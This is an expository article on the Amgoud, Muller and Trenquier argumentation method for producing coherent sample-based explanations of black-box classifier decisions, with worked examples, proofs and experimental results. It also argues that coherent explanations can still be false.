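# Explaining classifier decisions from a sample of cases: the argumentation method of Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier

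## The task: short reasons for a decision, and why a sample makes them clash

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applications into "accept" and "reject". Many modern classifiers have so many parameters that neither their designers nor the people they affect can follow how they reach a given output. Researchers call such a model a black box, and those working in explainable AI try to give reasons for its outputs. One much-studied kind of reason is a short list of facts about the case that were enough to settle the result. For example, the reason for a rejected loan application might be that the client is unemployed.

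Leila Amgoud and Philippe Muller work at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, and Henri Trenquier was a doctoral student at ANITI, an AI institute in the same city. In their 2023 paper, *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, they set out to produce reasons of this kind when only part of a classifier's behaviour is available, and to stop the reasons from contradicting one another. The work came out of a research chair at ANITI. *Empowering Data-driven AI by Argumentation and Persuasion*, by Amgoud, Lorini and colleagues, describes the chair's goal as explaining machine-learning predictions with logic and models of argument.

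### What counts as a reason

A toy loan classifier uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a job, owns a home, and has defaulted on a loan before. A *literal* is a feature paired with a value, such as "employed = no". An *instance* is a case with a value for every feature. The *feature space* is the set of all eight possible instances, including profiles that no applicant has ever had. In this example, the classifier accepts exactly those applicants who have a job and no past default.

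An *abductive explanation* of an instance I is a set L of literals that meets three conditions:

- L is part of I.
- Every instance in the whole feature space that contains L gets the same class as I.
- No smaller set inside L already meets the other two conditions.

For a jobless renter with a clean record, the only abductive explanation of the rejection is "employed = no". The classifier rejects all four profiles without a job, and the empty set does not guarantee rejection because some applicants are accepted. For an employed home owner with a clean record, the explanation of the acceptance needs two literals, "employed = yes" and "default = no".

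An instance can have several abductive explanations. In *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021) give the example of a bank that lends to a couple if at least one partner earns enough and at least one is young enough. If both partners meet both conditions, there are four explanations, because either partner's salary together with either partner's age guarantees the loan.

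### Why exact reasons are out of reach

Confirming that a set of literals guarantees a class requires considering every combination of values for the remaining features. In the toy example, "employed = no" leaves four profiles. With thirty yes/no features, a candidate reason of two literals leaves 2²⁸, about 268 million. If the only access to the classifier is to submit a case and see its class, every profile has to be tested, because a single one with a different class would disprove the reason.

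Knowing the classifier's internal workings does not help in general. Amgoud and colleagues cite Cooper and Marques-Silva for the claim that finding one abductive explanation of a black box is co-NP-complete. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) states more precisely that the co-NP-complete problem is *testing* whether a set of literals guarantees the class. One counterexample refutes a bad candidate, but there is no known short proof that a good candidate has no counterexample, and unless P = NP no algorithm settles every case in polynomial time. Finding a minimal reason takes one such test per literal, starting from the full instance and dropping each literal in turn if the rest still guarantee the class.

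Cooper and Marques-Silva show that exact explanations can be computed in polynomial time for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and for monotone classifiers, where raising a feature can only move the score in one direction. But using this result requires knowing that the classifier has one of these forms, which we don't know when it is a black box.

### Checking against a sample instead

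The method avoids this problem by testing candidate reasons only against a *sample* of instances whose class is already known. The sample may be the classifier's training data or a set generated for the purpose. Amgoud and colleagues require only that every class appear in it at least once. A *plausible explanation* of an instance in the sample is defined like an abductive explanation, except that the guarantee has to hold only across the sample.

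This takes little computation. According to *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024), with m instances and n features, testing a candidate takes on the order of m × n steps and finding a plausible explanation takes on the order of m × n², whatever the classifier.

Using a sample also lets bad reasons pass the test. Suppose the loan sample has just two applicants with clean records, a jobless renter who was rejected and an employed home owner who was accepted. "employed = no" passes as a reason for the rejection. "owner = no" also passes, because the only accepted applicant owns a home, even though the classifier ignores home ownership. "employed = yes" passes on its own as a reason for the acceptance, because the sample contains no employed applicant with a past default.

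Amgoud and colleagues prove that every abductive explanation of a sampled instance contains a plausible one, so checking reasons against a sample tends to shorten them. But a plausible explanation need not be part of an abductive one, and "owner = no" appears in no abductive explanation of the rejection. The classifier accepts an employed renter with a clean record, so adding that applicant to the sample rules out "owner = no" as a reason. Amgoud (2021) named *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* after this behaviour, in which new instances can invalidate a previously valid reason.

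Until the sample includes an employed renter, its two rows support both "owner = no, therefore reject" and "employed = yes, therefore accept". An employed renter matches both, so at least one of them must be wrong.

### LIME and Anchors

The two best-known tools that explain from samples have this problem in some form. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes its own sample around the instance being explained. For a text, it deletes words at random, runs the classifier on each variant, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. In a medical example, the output would show "sneeze" and "headache" counting towards flu and "no fatigue" counting against it. The linear model is meant to match the classifier only near the instance, and a reader can't easily tell how far that neighbourhood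 extends.

Two years later, the same researchers tried to fix this by replacing the weights with if-then rules (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin 2018, *Anchors*). A rule is an anchor if at least a set share (95% in their experiments) of the random variants of the instance that satisfy the rule get the same class as the instance. Anchors estimates that share by sampling, so a rule meets the threshold only with high probability. For a dataset of online loans, one of its rules predicts a bad loan if the applicant's credit score is at most 649.

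An anchor is close to a plausible explanation with some tolerance for exceptions. LIME fits that description less well because a list of weights is not a sufficient condition, although Amgoud and colleagues group the two together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that two anchors with different predictions may apply to the same case. They thought this unlikely, given the precision threshold, and proposed to alert the user and perhaps raise the threshold if it happened. But the threshold applies to an average over variants of one instance, so two rules can each clear 95% and still conflict on a case that is rare among the variants used to assess each rule.

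Amgoud (2021) attributed the problem to using a proper subset of the feature space, and no change to the threshold removes it. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) similarly found that an abstract family of methods modelled on LIME and Anchors violates an axiom meant to prevent incorrect explanations.

### Success and coherence

From that axiomatic work Amgoud and colleagues adapted two requirements for methods that pick their output from the plausible explanations.

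*Success*: every instance in the sample gets at least one explanation.

*Coherence* means that if two instances in the sample have different classes, any explanation of one is inconsistent with any explanation of the other. A set of literals is *consistent* if it gives no feature two values, so under coherence no possible instance matches explanations for two different classes.

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier again use a bank to illustrate a violation. The bank accepts one customer for the reason "age at most 45" and rejects another for the reason "salary at most 50K", where each range counts as a single value of its feature. A 30-year-old who earns 40K matches both reasons, so the first implies that the bank grants the loan and the second implies that it refuses.

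With plausible explanations, the contested case always lies outside the sample. If an instance in the sample matched both reasons, its known class would contradict at least one of them, and that reason would have failed the check. This is why the difficulty disappears when the sample is the entire feature space. Any two mutually consistent reasons match some common instance, and that instance has only one class, so reasons for different classes cannot be consistent with each other. Success also holds, because the full instance guarantees its own class and one can drop literals from it until dropping any more would lose that guarantee. Exact abductive explanations therefore satisfy both requirements.

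Coherence is hard to satisfy because the feature space includes combinations that nobody will ever meet. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui use a standard dataset of 101 zoo animals, in which "gives milk" is a plausible explanation for classing the antelope as a mammal and "has feathers" for classing the crow as a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but the two explanations still violate coherence. A method that uses only the sample can't safely ignore such conflicts, because the sample doesn't show whether a combination is impossible or just hasn't come up yet. Cooper and Amgoud add outside knowledge, for instance that only women can be pregnant, and remove the instances that violate it.

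### The 2021 function: delete every conflict

Amgoud's 2021 paper already contained a method that guarantees coherence. The method keeps a plausible explanation only if that explanation is inconsistent with every plausible explanation of every instance in another class. When two explanations conflict, it discards both.

Deleting every explanation that conflicts with another can leave none, as an example in Amgoud's talk *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (2021) shows. The example has seven instances with four yes/no features (vacation, concert, meeting, exhibition) and a classifier that predicts whether a person goes hiking. In all seven, the people on vacation have no meeting and the people not on vacation have one. So "no vacation" is a plausible explanation for not hiking and "no meeting" is one for hiking, and they clash over a person who has neither. "Meeting" and "vacation" clash in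 the same way over a person who has both. The only other plausible explanation, "concert and no exhibition" for not hiking, clashes with both reasons for hiking. Since all five explanations are in conflict, the function deletes them all, and none of the seven instances gets a reason.

The example does not require that much caution. Explaining every hiker by "vacation" and every non-hiker by "no vacation" gives each instance a reason, and no reasons clash. In the two-row loan sample, employment alone would likewise be enough. One might therefore hope that a better way of choosing among the plausible explanations would always achieve both success and coherence.

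### Why no choice always works

It would not. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method that selects from the plausible explanations satisfies success and coherence for every classifier and every sample. Their proof is in a technical annex, but Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui print one in their own appendix, and it needs only three rows:

| f₁ | f₂ | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
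| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Row 01 has four candidate reasons. The empty set matches all three rows, so it doesn't guarantee a class. "f₁ = 0" also matches row 00, which has another class, so it isn't valid. "f₂ = 1" matches only row 01, so it is valid. The full pair is valid too, but it isn't minimal, because "f₁ = 0" can be dropped. "f₂ = 1" is therefore the only plausible explanation for row 01. The same steps with the features swapped show that "f₁ = 1" is the only one for row 10.

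Success requires the method to return both reasons. The unseen instance 11 matches both, and they support different classes, so coherence fails. A better selection rule would not help, because the method had no alternatives to choose from.

Row 00 does the work in this proof. If it had class 0, "f₁ = 0" would be a valid reason for row 01 and would not clash with "f₁ = 1". Since the proof uses the extra class to block that exit, one might wonder whether ordinary yes/no classifiers are safe. They aren't; a third feature can do the same job. Take features a, b and c and these four rows:

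| a | b | c | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | plus |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | plus |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | minus |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | minus |

Rows 000 (a plus) and 100 (a minus) differ only in a, so any reason for 000 must include "a = 0", or it would match 100 as well. No other row has a = 0, so that literal is sufficient by itself, and minimality rules out adding others. Rows 111 (a minus) and 101 (a plus) differ only in b, so every reason for 111 must include "b = 1", which no other row shares. Rows 000 and 111 therefore have exactly one plausible explanation each. The unseen instance 010 matches both explanations, one for plus and the other for minus.

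The proof depends on minimality: if the reason for 000 could include the unneeded literal "b = 0", there would be no clash. Because reasons must be minimal, at least one of the clashing reasons has to be deleted. The reasons for the other two rows, "b = 0 and c = 1" for 101 and "a = 1 and c = 0" for 100, don't clash with any other reason. The 2021 function would delete both "a = 0" and "b = 1", leaving two of the four rows without an explanation. Deleting just one of them would restore coherence and leave only one row unexplained, but the sample gives no basis for choosing which to delete.

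## Building the explanations: from sample rows to accepted arguments

The method of Amgoud and colleagues has an explicit setting for which reasons to delete. The procedure lists all the plausible explanations in the sample and identifies the conflicts among them. It then finds every conflict-free set that cannot be enlarged without creating a conflict, and applies a fixed rule to decide which of those sets count.

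Their running example has four yes/no features, three classes and a sample of seven rows. The feature space contains 16 instances, so nine are unseen.

| Row | Class | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I1 | c1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I2 | c1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| I3 | c0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I4 | c2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I5 | c1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I6 | c2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I7 | c2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

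### Listing the arguments

An *argument* is a plausible explanation paired with the class it supports. One way to find the arguments for a row is to compare it with each row of a different class, as with the earlier four-row sample. For each comparison, the explanation has to include at least one feature on which the two rows differ.

I3 is the only row in class c0. It differs from I4 only in f₃, so every explanation for I3 includes "f₃ = 0". That literal also separates I3 from I2, I5 and I6, which leaves I1 and I7. I3 differs from I1 in f₁ and f₂, and from I7 in f₀ and f₂, so adding "f₂ = 0" separates it from both. The only other minimal option is to add both "f₁ = 1", which separates I3 from I1, and "f₀ = 0", which separates it from I7. I3 therefore has two plausible explanations, a1 and a2 in the table below. The same comparison for the other rows gives six more.

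| Argument | Literals | Class | Sample rows matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | f₂ = 0, f₃ = 0 | c0 | I3 |
| a2 | f₀ = 0, f₁ = 1, f₃ = 0 | c0 | I3 |
| a3 | f₂ = 1, f₃ = 1 | c1 | I2, I5 |
| a4 | f₁ = 0 | c1 | I1, I2 |
| a5 | f₀ = 0, f₂ = 1 | c1 | I1, I2, I5 |
| a6 | f₀ = 1 | c2 | I6, I7 |
| a7 | f₂ = 0, f₃ = 1 | c2 | I4, I6 |
| a8 | f₁ = 1, f₂ = 1, f₃ = 0 | c2 | I7 |

An argument belongs to a class rather than to a particular row, so the 14 explanations counted row by row reduce to eight distinct arguments. The definition also requires an argument's literals to match at least one row in the sample. Without this condition, "f₀ = 1 and f₁ = 0", which matches no row, would count as a reason for all three classes, because no row could contradict it.

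### Finding the attacks

Two arguments *attack* each other if they support different classes and their combined literals are consistent. For example, a1 and a6 attack each other because a1 supports c0, a6 supports c2, and they have no feature in common, so some instances match both. a1 and a7 do not attack each other because they require different values of f₃, so no instance can match both. Of the 21 pairs of arguments for different classes, eight attack each other.

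| Attack | Unseen instances that match both (f₀f₁f₂f₃) |
| --- | --- |
| a1 – a4 | 0000, 1000 |
| a1 – a6 | 1000, 1100 |
| a2 – a5 | 0110 |
| a2 – a8 | 0110 |
| a3 – a6 | 1011, 1111 |
| a4 – a6 | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 |
| a4 – a7 | 0001, 1001 |
| a5 – a8 | 0110 |

All nine unseen instances appear in the right-hand column, so the plausible explanations contradict one another about every case outside the sample, and 0110 matches reasons for all three classes. Two conflicting reasons may also both be wrong. For example, Amgoud and colleagues suppose at one point that the classifier puts 1100 in class c1, which would refute both a1 and a6.

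### Computing the stable extensions

To resolve the conflicts, the method uses a theory of argumentation that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The theory depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. A *stable extension* is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack every argument outside the set. It is one way of settling all the conflicts, in which its members are accepted and every other argument is rejected because an accepted one attacks it.

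In Dung's general setting, a stable extension may not exist. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a, and there are no other attacks. A conflict-free set can contain at most one of the three, say a, but a doesn't attack c, so the set isn't stable.

This can't happen with plausible explanations, because their attacks are always mutual. The order of two arguments doesn't affect whether their sets of literals are consistent together or whether their classes differ. One can start with any argument and keep adding others that conflict with none already chosen. When no more can be added, every argument left out conflicts with a chosen one, which therefore attacks it. Coste-Marquis, Devred and Marquis, in *Symmetric Argumentation Frameworks*, prove that when attacks are mutual, the stable extensions are exactly the conflict-free sets that cannot be enlarged, and that every argument belongs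 to at least one of them.

In the example, the arguments fall into two groups with no attacks between them. In the group of a2, a5 and a8, each argument attacks the other two, so an extension contains exactly one of them. The group of a1, a3, a4, a6 and a7 has three maximal conflict-free sets: {a1, a3, a7}, {a3, a4} and {a6, a7}. An extension combines any choice from the first group with any choice from the second, so there are nine extensions. An extension *covers* a row if at least one of its arguments matches that row.

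| Extension | Arguments | Rows covered | Classes supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | a1, a2, a3, a7 | I2, I3, I4, I5, I6 | c0, c1, c2 |
| E2 | a1, a3, a5, a7 | all except I7 | c0, c1, c2 |
| E3 | a1, a3, a7, a8 | all except I1 | c0, c1, c2 |
| E4 | a2, a3, a4 | I1, I2, I3, I5 | c0, c1 |
| E5 | a3, a4, a5 | I1, I2, I5 | c1 |
| E6 | a3, a4, a8 | I1, I2, I5, I7 | c1, c2 |
| E7 | a2, a6, a7 | I3, I4, I6, I7 | c0, c2 |
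| E8 | a5, a6, a7 | all except I3 | c1, c2 |
| E9 | a6, a7, a8 | I4, I6, I7 | c2 |

No extension covers all seven rows, because none can cover I1, I3 and I7 together. Only a4 and a5 cover I1, and only a6 and a8 cover I7. Since a4 attacks a6 and a5 attacks a8, an extension that covers both rows must contain either a5 and a6 or a4 and a8. Only a1 and a2 cover I3, and each pair attacks both of them: a6 attacks a1 and a5 attacks a2, while a4 attacks a1 and a8 attacks a2. The sample is therefore another case of the impossibility theorem, since no coherent set of plausible explanations can explain more than six of its rows.

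### Selecting extensions and accepting arguments

A *selection function* decides which extensions count. Amgoud and colleagues define seven:

- Max keeps all of them.
- Card keeps those with the most arguments.
- Cardi keeps those that cover the most rows. Incli is more permissive and drops an extension only if another one covers all the same rows and at least one more.
- Cardc and Inclc do the same for classes.
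- Mix applies Cardi first and then keeps the extensions that support the most classes among those that remain.

The row-based functions are meant to come closer to success. Amgoud and colleagues recommend Mix for fields such as banking and healthcare, where the people affected by decisions ask for reasons. They recommend Cardc for designers who want an overview of a classifier's behaviour, especially when there are many classes.

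Usually more than one extension remains, so the method also needs an *inference rule*. *Universal inference* accepts an argument only if it belongs to every selected extension. *Existential inference* accepts it if it belongs to at least one. The explanations of a row are then the accepted arguments that match it and support its class. Universal inference gives these results on the seven rows:

| Selection function | Extensions selected | Arguments accepted | Rows explained |
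| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | E1 to E9 | none | 0 |
| Card, Cardc, Inclc | E1, E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | 5 |
| Cardi, Incli | E2, E3, E8 | a7 | 2 |
| Mix | E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | 5 |

Under Card, for instance, the explanation of I3 is "f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 0". I2 and I5 share the explanation "f₂ = 1 and f₃ = 1", and I4 and I6 share "f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 1". I1 and I7 get no explanation, although each has two plausible ones.

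Max produces no explanations in the example because every argument there has an attacker. Each attacker belongs to some extension, and that extension can't also contain the attacked argument. Only unattacked arguments can belong to all extensions, so Max with universal inference gives the same output as the function Amgoud proposed in 2021.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues had already called this kind of acceptance "rather poor" for mutual attacks and suggested keeping only the largest extensions, which is what Card does. They also suggested preferring extensions whose members face fewer attacks. On the seven rows, the attacks on each extension's members add up to six for all nine extensions, so the sum doesn't distinguish between them. Comparing extensions by their most heavily attacked member would select E1, E2 and E3, the same three as Card.

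Amgoud and colleagues consider Card less interesting than Mix and Cardc because the largest extension may support only one class. They give E1 as an example and say that all its arguments support c0. This is a mistake, since a1 and a2 support c0 but a3 supports c1 and a7 supports c2. Their results also show that Card explains I2 and I5, which are both in c1. The concern is still reasonable in general, because E5 and E9 each support a single class and the definition of Card does not prevent such an extension from being the largest.

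### Why the function that covers the most rows explains only two

Cardi explains only I4 and I6, fewer rows than Card does, even though it selects the extensions that cover the most rows. Each of its three extensions covers six rows.

The loss occurs because E2, E3 and E8 tie at six rows each. E2 and E3 share a1, a3 and a7, but E8 contains a6, which attacks both a1 and a3. Universal inference keeps only the arguments common to all three extensions, which leaves just a7. Mix drops E8, which has no argument for c0, and so recovers a1 and a3.

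Selecting fewer extensions can only add to the arguments they share. Mix selects a subset of the extensions that Cardi selects, so it never explains fewer rows than Cardi. Amgoud and colleagues also write that Mix with universal inference "maximizes the number of instances for which explanations are provided". Their example doesn't support this, because Mix explains five rows, no more than Card, when six is possible. Mix maximises the number of rows that each selected extension covers before the method discards the arguments that the extensions don't all share.

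The method could explain six rows by keeping one of the tied extensions and ignoring the others. The explanations would still be coherent, because no argument in an extension attacks another, but the choice of extension would be arbitrary. E2 explains I1 but not I7, while E3 explains I7 but not I1. The two extensions differ only in that E2 contains a5 and E3 contains a8, and these two reasons conflict only on the instance 0110, whose class the sample doesn't show. Which row gets an explanation would therefore depend on something like the order of the rows. Universal inference avoids this by leaving both rows unexplained.

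Ties can also remove the whole advantage over the 2021 function. The earlier four-row sample with features a, b and c has four arguments and one attack, between "a = 0" and "b = 1", so it has two extensions. Each contains one of these two arguments and both of the others. The extensions tie on arguments, rows and classes, so every selection function keeps both, and only two of the four rows get an explanation.

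### What each combination guarantees

Amgoud and colleagues prove which pairs of settings guarantee success or coherence when there is more than one stable extension:

- A function guarantees coherence if and only if it uses universal inference.
- A function guarantees success if and only if it combines Max with existential inference.

Universal inference guarantees coherence under any selection function because all the arguments it accepts belong to the same extension. An extension is conflict-free, so any two of its arguments for different classes are inconsistent with each other. Existential inference can accept conflicting arguments from different extensions. Under Card, for example, it would accept a2 from E1 and a5 from E2, which attack each other.

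Max with existential inference accepts every argument, because every argument belongs to some extension. It therefore returns all the plausible explanations, including at least one for each row in the sample. But this is the original list with its conflicts unresolved, so the argumentation step has no effect.

The other existential functions are harder to justify. They all explain every one of the seven rows (under Card, for example, a5 from E2 explains I1 and a8 from E3 explains I7), but they may not explain every row in other samples. If a selection function picks just one extension, existential and universal inference accept the same arguments, and any row that the extension doesn't cover goes unexplained. Since these functions guarantee neither property, Amgoud and colleagues call them "not reasonable" and include them only for completeness.

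If there are no attacks, the only stable extension contains every argument. All the functions then return every plausible explanation, and both properties hold for that sample.

### What the procedure costs

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui point out that finding one plausible explanation for one row takes little computation. The argumentation method requires all of a row's plausible explanations, and there may be exponentially many. Take a sample with 30 yes/no features in which one row belongs to the first class and 15 rows belong to the second. Suppose the first of the 15 differs from the single row only in features 1 and 2, the next only in features 3 and 4, and so on. A minimal reason for the single row contains exactly one feature from each pair, so that row has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, plausible explanations, even though the sample has only 16 rows.

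The number of extensions can grow exponentially with the number of arguments. The seven-row example has two separate groups with three options each, which makes nine extensions. An attack graph (the network with arguments as points and attacks as links) with 20 such groups would have 3²⁰ extensions, or about 3.5 billion.

Some selection functions don't require listing the extensions. Max with universal inference only requires comparing the arguments in pairs and keeping those without an attacker. Card requires computing at least the size of the largest conflict-free set. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard for graphs in general.

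Amgoud and colleagues' definition of attack implies a shortcut for classifiers with two classes, though they don't discuss it. Attacks only link arguments for different classes, so with two classes the attack graph is bipartite, meaning its points form two groups and every link runs between them. A *matching* is a set of attacks in which no argument appears twice. A conflict-free set can contain at most one argument from each matched pair, so it leaves out at least one argument per pair. A theorem by Dénes Kőnig implies that in a bipartite graph, some conflict-free set leaves out exactly as many arguments as there are pairs in the largest matching. Standard algorithms find a largest matching in polynomial time, which gives the size of the largest conflict-free set.

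The same calculation also shows which arguments universal inference accepts under Card. An argument belongs to every largest extension exactly when removing it from the graph makes the largest conflict-free set smaller, so checking each argument takes one more matching. In the four-row sample, the largest matching has one pair, so the largest extensions have 4 − 1 = 3 arguments. Removing "a = 0" leaves three arguments with no attacks, so the maximum is still three and Card doesn't accept "a = 0". Removing "b = 0 and c = 1" leaves three arguments with one attack, so the maximum falls to two and Card accepts "b = 0 and c = 1".

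The shortcut takes polynomial time in the number of arguments, but that number may be exponential in the number of features. It also requires a bipartite graph, and with three classes the graph need not be bipartite, as the mutual attacks among a2, a5 and a8 show. The shortcut does not apply directly to Cardi, which counts rows instead of arguments, because several arguments in an extension may cover the same row.

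## Checking the explanations: what the tests measured and what coherence guarantees

Amgoud and colleagues ran two experiments on five tabular datasets. Diabetes and titanic come from the data-science website Kaggle. Adult, lending and recidivism come from the experiments on Anchors, though they used shortened versions of adult and recidivism. For each dataset, they built the whole feature space, shuffled its instances and kept a percentage of them as the sample for generating arguments.

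This design only suits small feature spaces, since thirty yes/no features already give more than a billion instances. Its advantage is that the class of every instance is available, including those outside the sample.

The researchers implemented five functions: the one that returns every plausible explanation, and Max, Card, Cardi and Cardc with universal inference.

### How many reasons escape attack

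In the first experiment, Amgoud and colleagues use the percentage of arguments that have no attacker as their measure of how many plausible explanations are correct.

| Dataset | 50% of the space in the sample | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.52 | 7.78 | 27.36 | 50.48 |
| Diabetes | 1.01 | 13.18 | 37.60 | 60.36 |
| Lending | 0.85 | 13.76 | 41.51 | 66.66 |
| Titanic | 3.48 | 16.39 | 32.63 | 50.74 |
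| Recidivism | 0.04 | 2.84 | 16.03 | 38.96 |

The figure is at most 0.02% for any dataset when the sample covers a quarter of the space, and it reaches 100% only when the sample covers the entire space. Amgoud and colleagues conclude that someone who samples a small part of the space is very unlikely to find correct explanations.

The figures are so low partly because a single unseen instance can cause many attacks. Suppose all features are yes/no, and an unseen instance y differs in just one feature from a sampled row x in class B. The literals that x and y share match no other instance, so they guarantee class B on the sample. Some minimal part of them is therefore an argument for B that matches y, and it attacks every argument for another class that also matches y. An argument for class A can escape attack only if none of the unseen instances it matches is one feature away from a sampled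 row in class B. An argument that leaves ten features open matches 1,024 instances, and a random sample of 93.75% of the space would miss about 64 of them. The attacks occur even if most of those 64 are really in class A.

Amgoud and colleagues note that real instances may occupy only a small part of the feature space, though this is usually hard to know in practice. If so, some attacks concern cases that never occur, such as the animal with both milk and feathers, and the percentages are too pessimistic. Cooper and Amgoud allow for this with a version of coherence in which two reasons clash only if some *possible* instance matches both. Some odd combinations are possible, however. The platypus both milks its young and lays eggs, so it matches both reasons in their example, where a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs.

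### How many decisions get an explanation

The second experiment measures the percentage of instances that receive at least one explanation.

| Function (with universal inference) | Adult | Diabetes | Titanic | Recidivism | Lending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cardc | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card | 40 | 60 | 43 | 48 | 48 |
| Cardi | 14 | 36 | 81 | 96 | 42 |

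Max accepts exactly the unattacked arguments, so its zeros mean that practically every argument was attacked. In the first experiment, this held for all five datasets only when the sample was a quarter of the space or less. The samples in the second experiment were probably about that small, but the paper's main text doesn't give their size.

Cardc keeps the extensions that support the most classes, and Amgoud and colleagues attribute its zeros to these datasets having only two classes. By definition, arguments for the same class never attack each other, so an extension that supports only one class must contain every argument for that class. With two classes, there can be at most two such extensions. Cardc drops at most those two, which makes it almost the same as Max.

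Card does better than Cardi on adult, diabetes and lending, and Cardi does better on titanic and recidivism. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but small examples show how either can do better. In the earlier seven-row example, Card explained five rows and Cardi only two, because Cardi's three tied extensions shared only one argument.

A sample that Cooper and Amgoud use for another purpose gives the opposite result. It has four yes/no features, and the classifier outputs 1 if f₁ and f₂ are both 1 or if f₃ and f₄ are both 1. The sample contains 0100, 0101 and 0110 from class 0, and 0011, 1101 and 1111 from class 1. Comparing the rows gives six arguments.

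| Argument | Literals | Class | Sample rows matched | Attackers | Exceptions in the whole feature space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b1 | f₁ = 1 | 1 | 1101, 1111 | b4 | 3 of 8 |
| b2 | f₂ = 0 | 1 | 0011 | b4, b6 | 6 of 8 |
| b3 | f₃ = 1, f₄ = 1 | 1 | 0011, 1111 | b5 | none |
| b4 | f₄ = 0 | 0 | 0100, 0110 | b1, b2 | 2 of 8 |
| b5 | f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1 | 0 | 0100, 0101, 0110 | b3 | 1 of 4 |
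| b6 | f₁ = 0, f₃ = 0 | 0 | 0100, 0101 | b2 | none |

There are six stable extensions, each with three arguments. Card therefore keeps all six, and since they have no argument in common, it explains nothing. Only {b1, b2, b5} covers all six rows, so Cardi selects that extension alone and explains every row. The results differ because of the number of tied extensions, which depends on the sample.

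### Coherent explanations that are false

All three arguments that Cardi accepts on this sample are false, even though every row has an explanation and no two explanations clash. The worst is "f₂ = 0, so class 1", which gives the wrong class for six of the eight instances it matches. Cardi rejects the only two true arguments, b3 and b6.

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier describe coherence as "correctness of explanations" in their abstract, and state in their conclusion that some of the functions guarantee correct outcomes. The 2023 overview of the research chair by Amgoud and colleagues also pairs coherence with correctness. This pairing is a mistake if "correct" means that the reason holds across the whole feature space, as the definition of an abductive explanation requires.

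The paper's own seven-row example contradicts the claim. Under Card, Cardc, Inclc and Mix, the only explanation of I3 is "f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 0" for class c0, which is false if the unseen instance 1100 is in class c1, as Amgoud and colleagues suppose. Adding "f₀ = 0" to the reason would exclude 1100, but reasons must be minimal, and the extra literal isn't needed to fit the seven rows.

An argument with no attackers can be false too. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui give an example of a classifier with two features that outputs 1 when exactly one feature is 1. The sample contains only 00, in class 0, and 01, in class 1. This sample yields two arguments, "f₂ = 0, so class 0" and "f₂ = 1, so class 1". They require different values of f₂, so neither attacks the other, but the unseen instance 10 refutes the first and 11 refutes the second. The measure from the first experiment would be 100% here, although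 both arguments are false.

The measure can also be too low. In another of their examples, the sample contains 00 and 10 in class 0 and 11 in class 1. "f₁ = 0, so class 0" and "f₂ = 1, so class 1" attack each other because both match 01. Exactly one of them is true, whichever class 01 has. The third argument, "f₂ = 0, so class 0", is true and unattacked. Two of the three arguments are therefore true, but only one is unattacked. Max would delete both clashing arguments, including the true one.

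The first experiment measures how often plausible explanations conflict, which is only a rough proxy for how often they are wrong. The researchers could have measured correctness directly, because generating arguments from 100% of the space requires the class of every instance, and those classes are enough to check each argument for exceptions. The second experiment doesn't measure correctness either. Cardi would score 100% on the six-row sample while giving only false explanations, so its 96% on recidivism doesn't show how many of the explanations were true.

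### What coherence does guarantee

Coherence still rules out certain errors. If a method returns two clashing reasons, at least one of them is false, whereas the reasons in a coherent set might all be true.

This also means true arguments never attack one another, so some stable extension contains all of them. The sample doesn't show which one. In the six-row example, {b1, b3, b6} and {b3, b4, b6} both contain the two true arguments, but each also contains a false one, and Cardi selects neither. The number of true arguments can't exceed the size of the largest extension, which is three out of six arguments in this example and four out of eight in the seven-row example. At most half of the plausible explanations can therefore be correct in either case. The same calculation on the five datasets would have given an upper limit on the share of correct explanations, which the percentage of unattacked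 arguments doesn't provide.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that if a coherent set of explanations includes at least one for every row of a sample, then some classifier agrees with the real one on the whole sample and makes all the explanations true. They construct this classifier by giving each instance that matches an explanation the class that explanation supports, and giving every other instance an arbitrary class. Coherence ensures that no instance gets two classes.

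For b1, b2 and b5, the constructed classifier outputs 0 when f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. It agrees with the real classifier on all six sampled rows, so we can't tell the two apart from the sample, but it disagrees on seven of the ten unseen instances. Cardi's explanations correctly describe the constructed classifier.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui acknowledge that explanations from such a substitute may not be explanations of the real classifier. Cooper and Amgoud likewise write that sample-based explanations are "only valid for the instances in the dataset".

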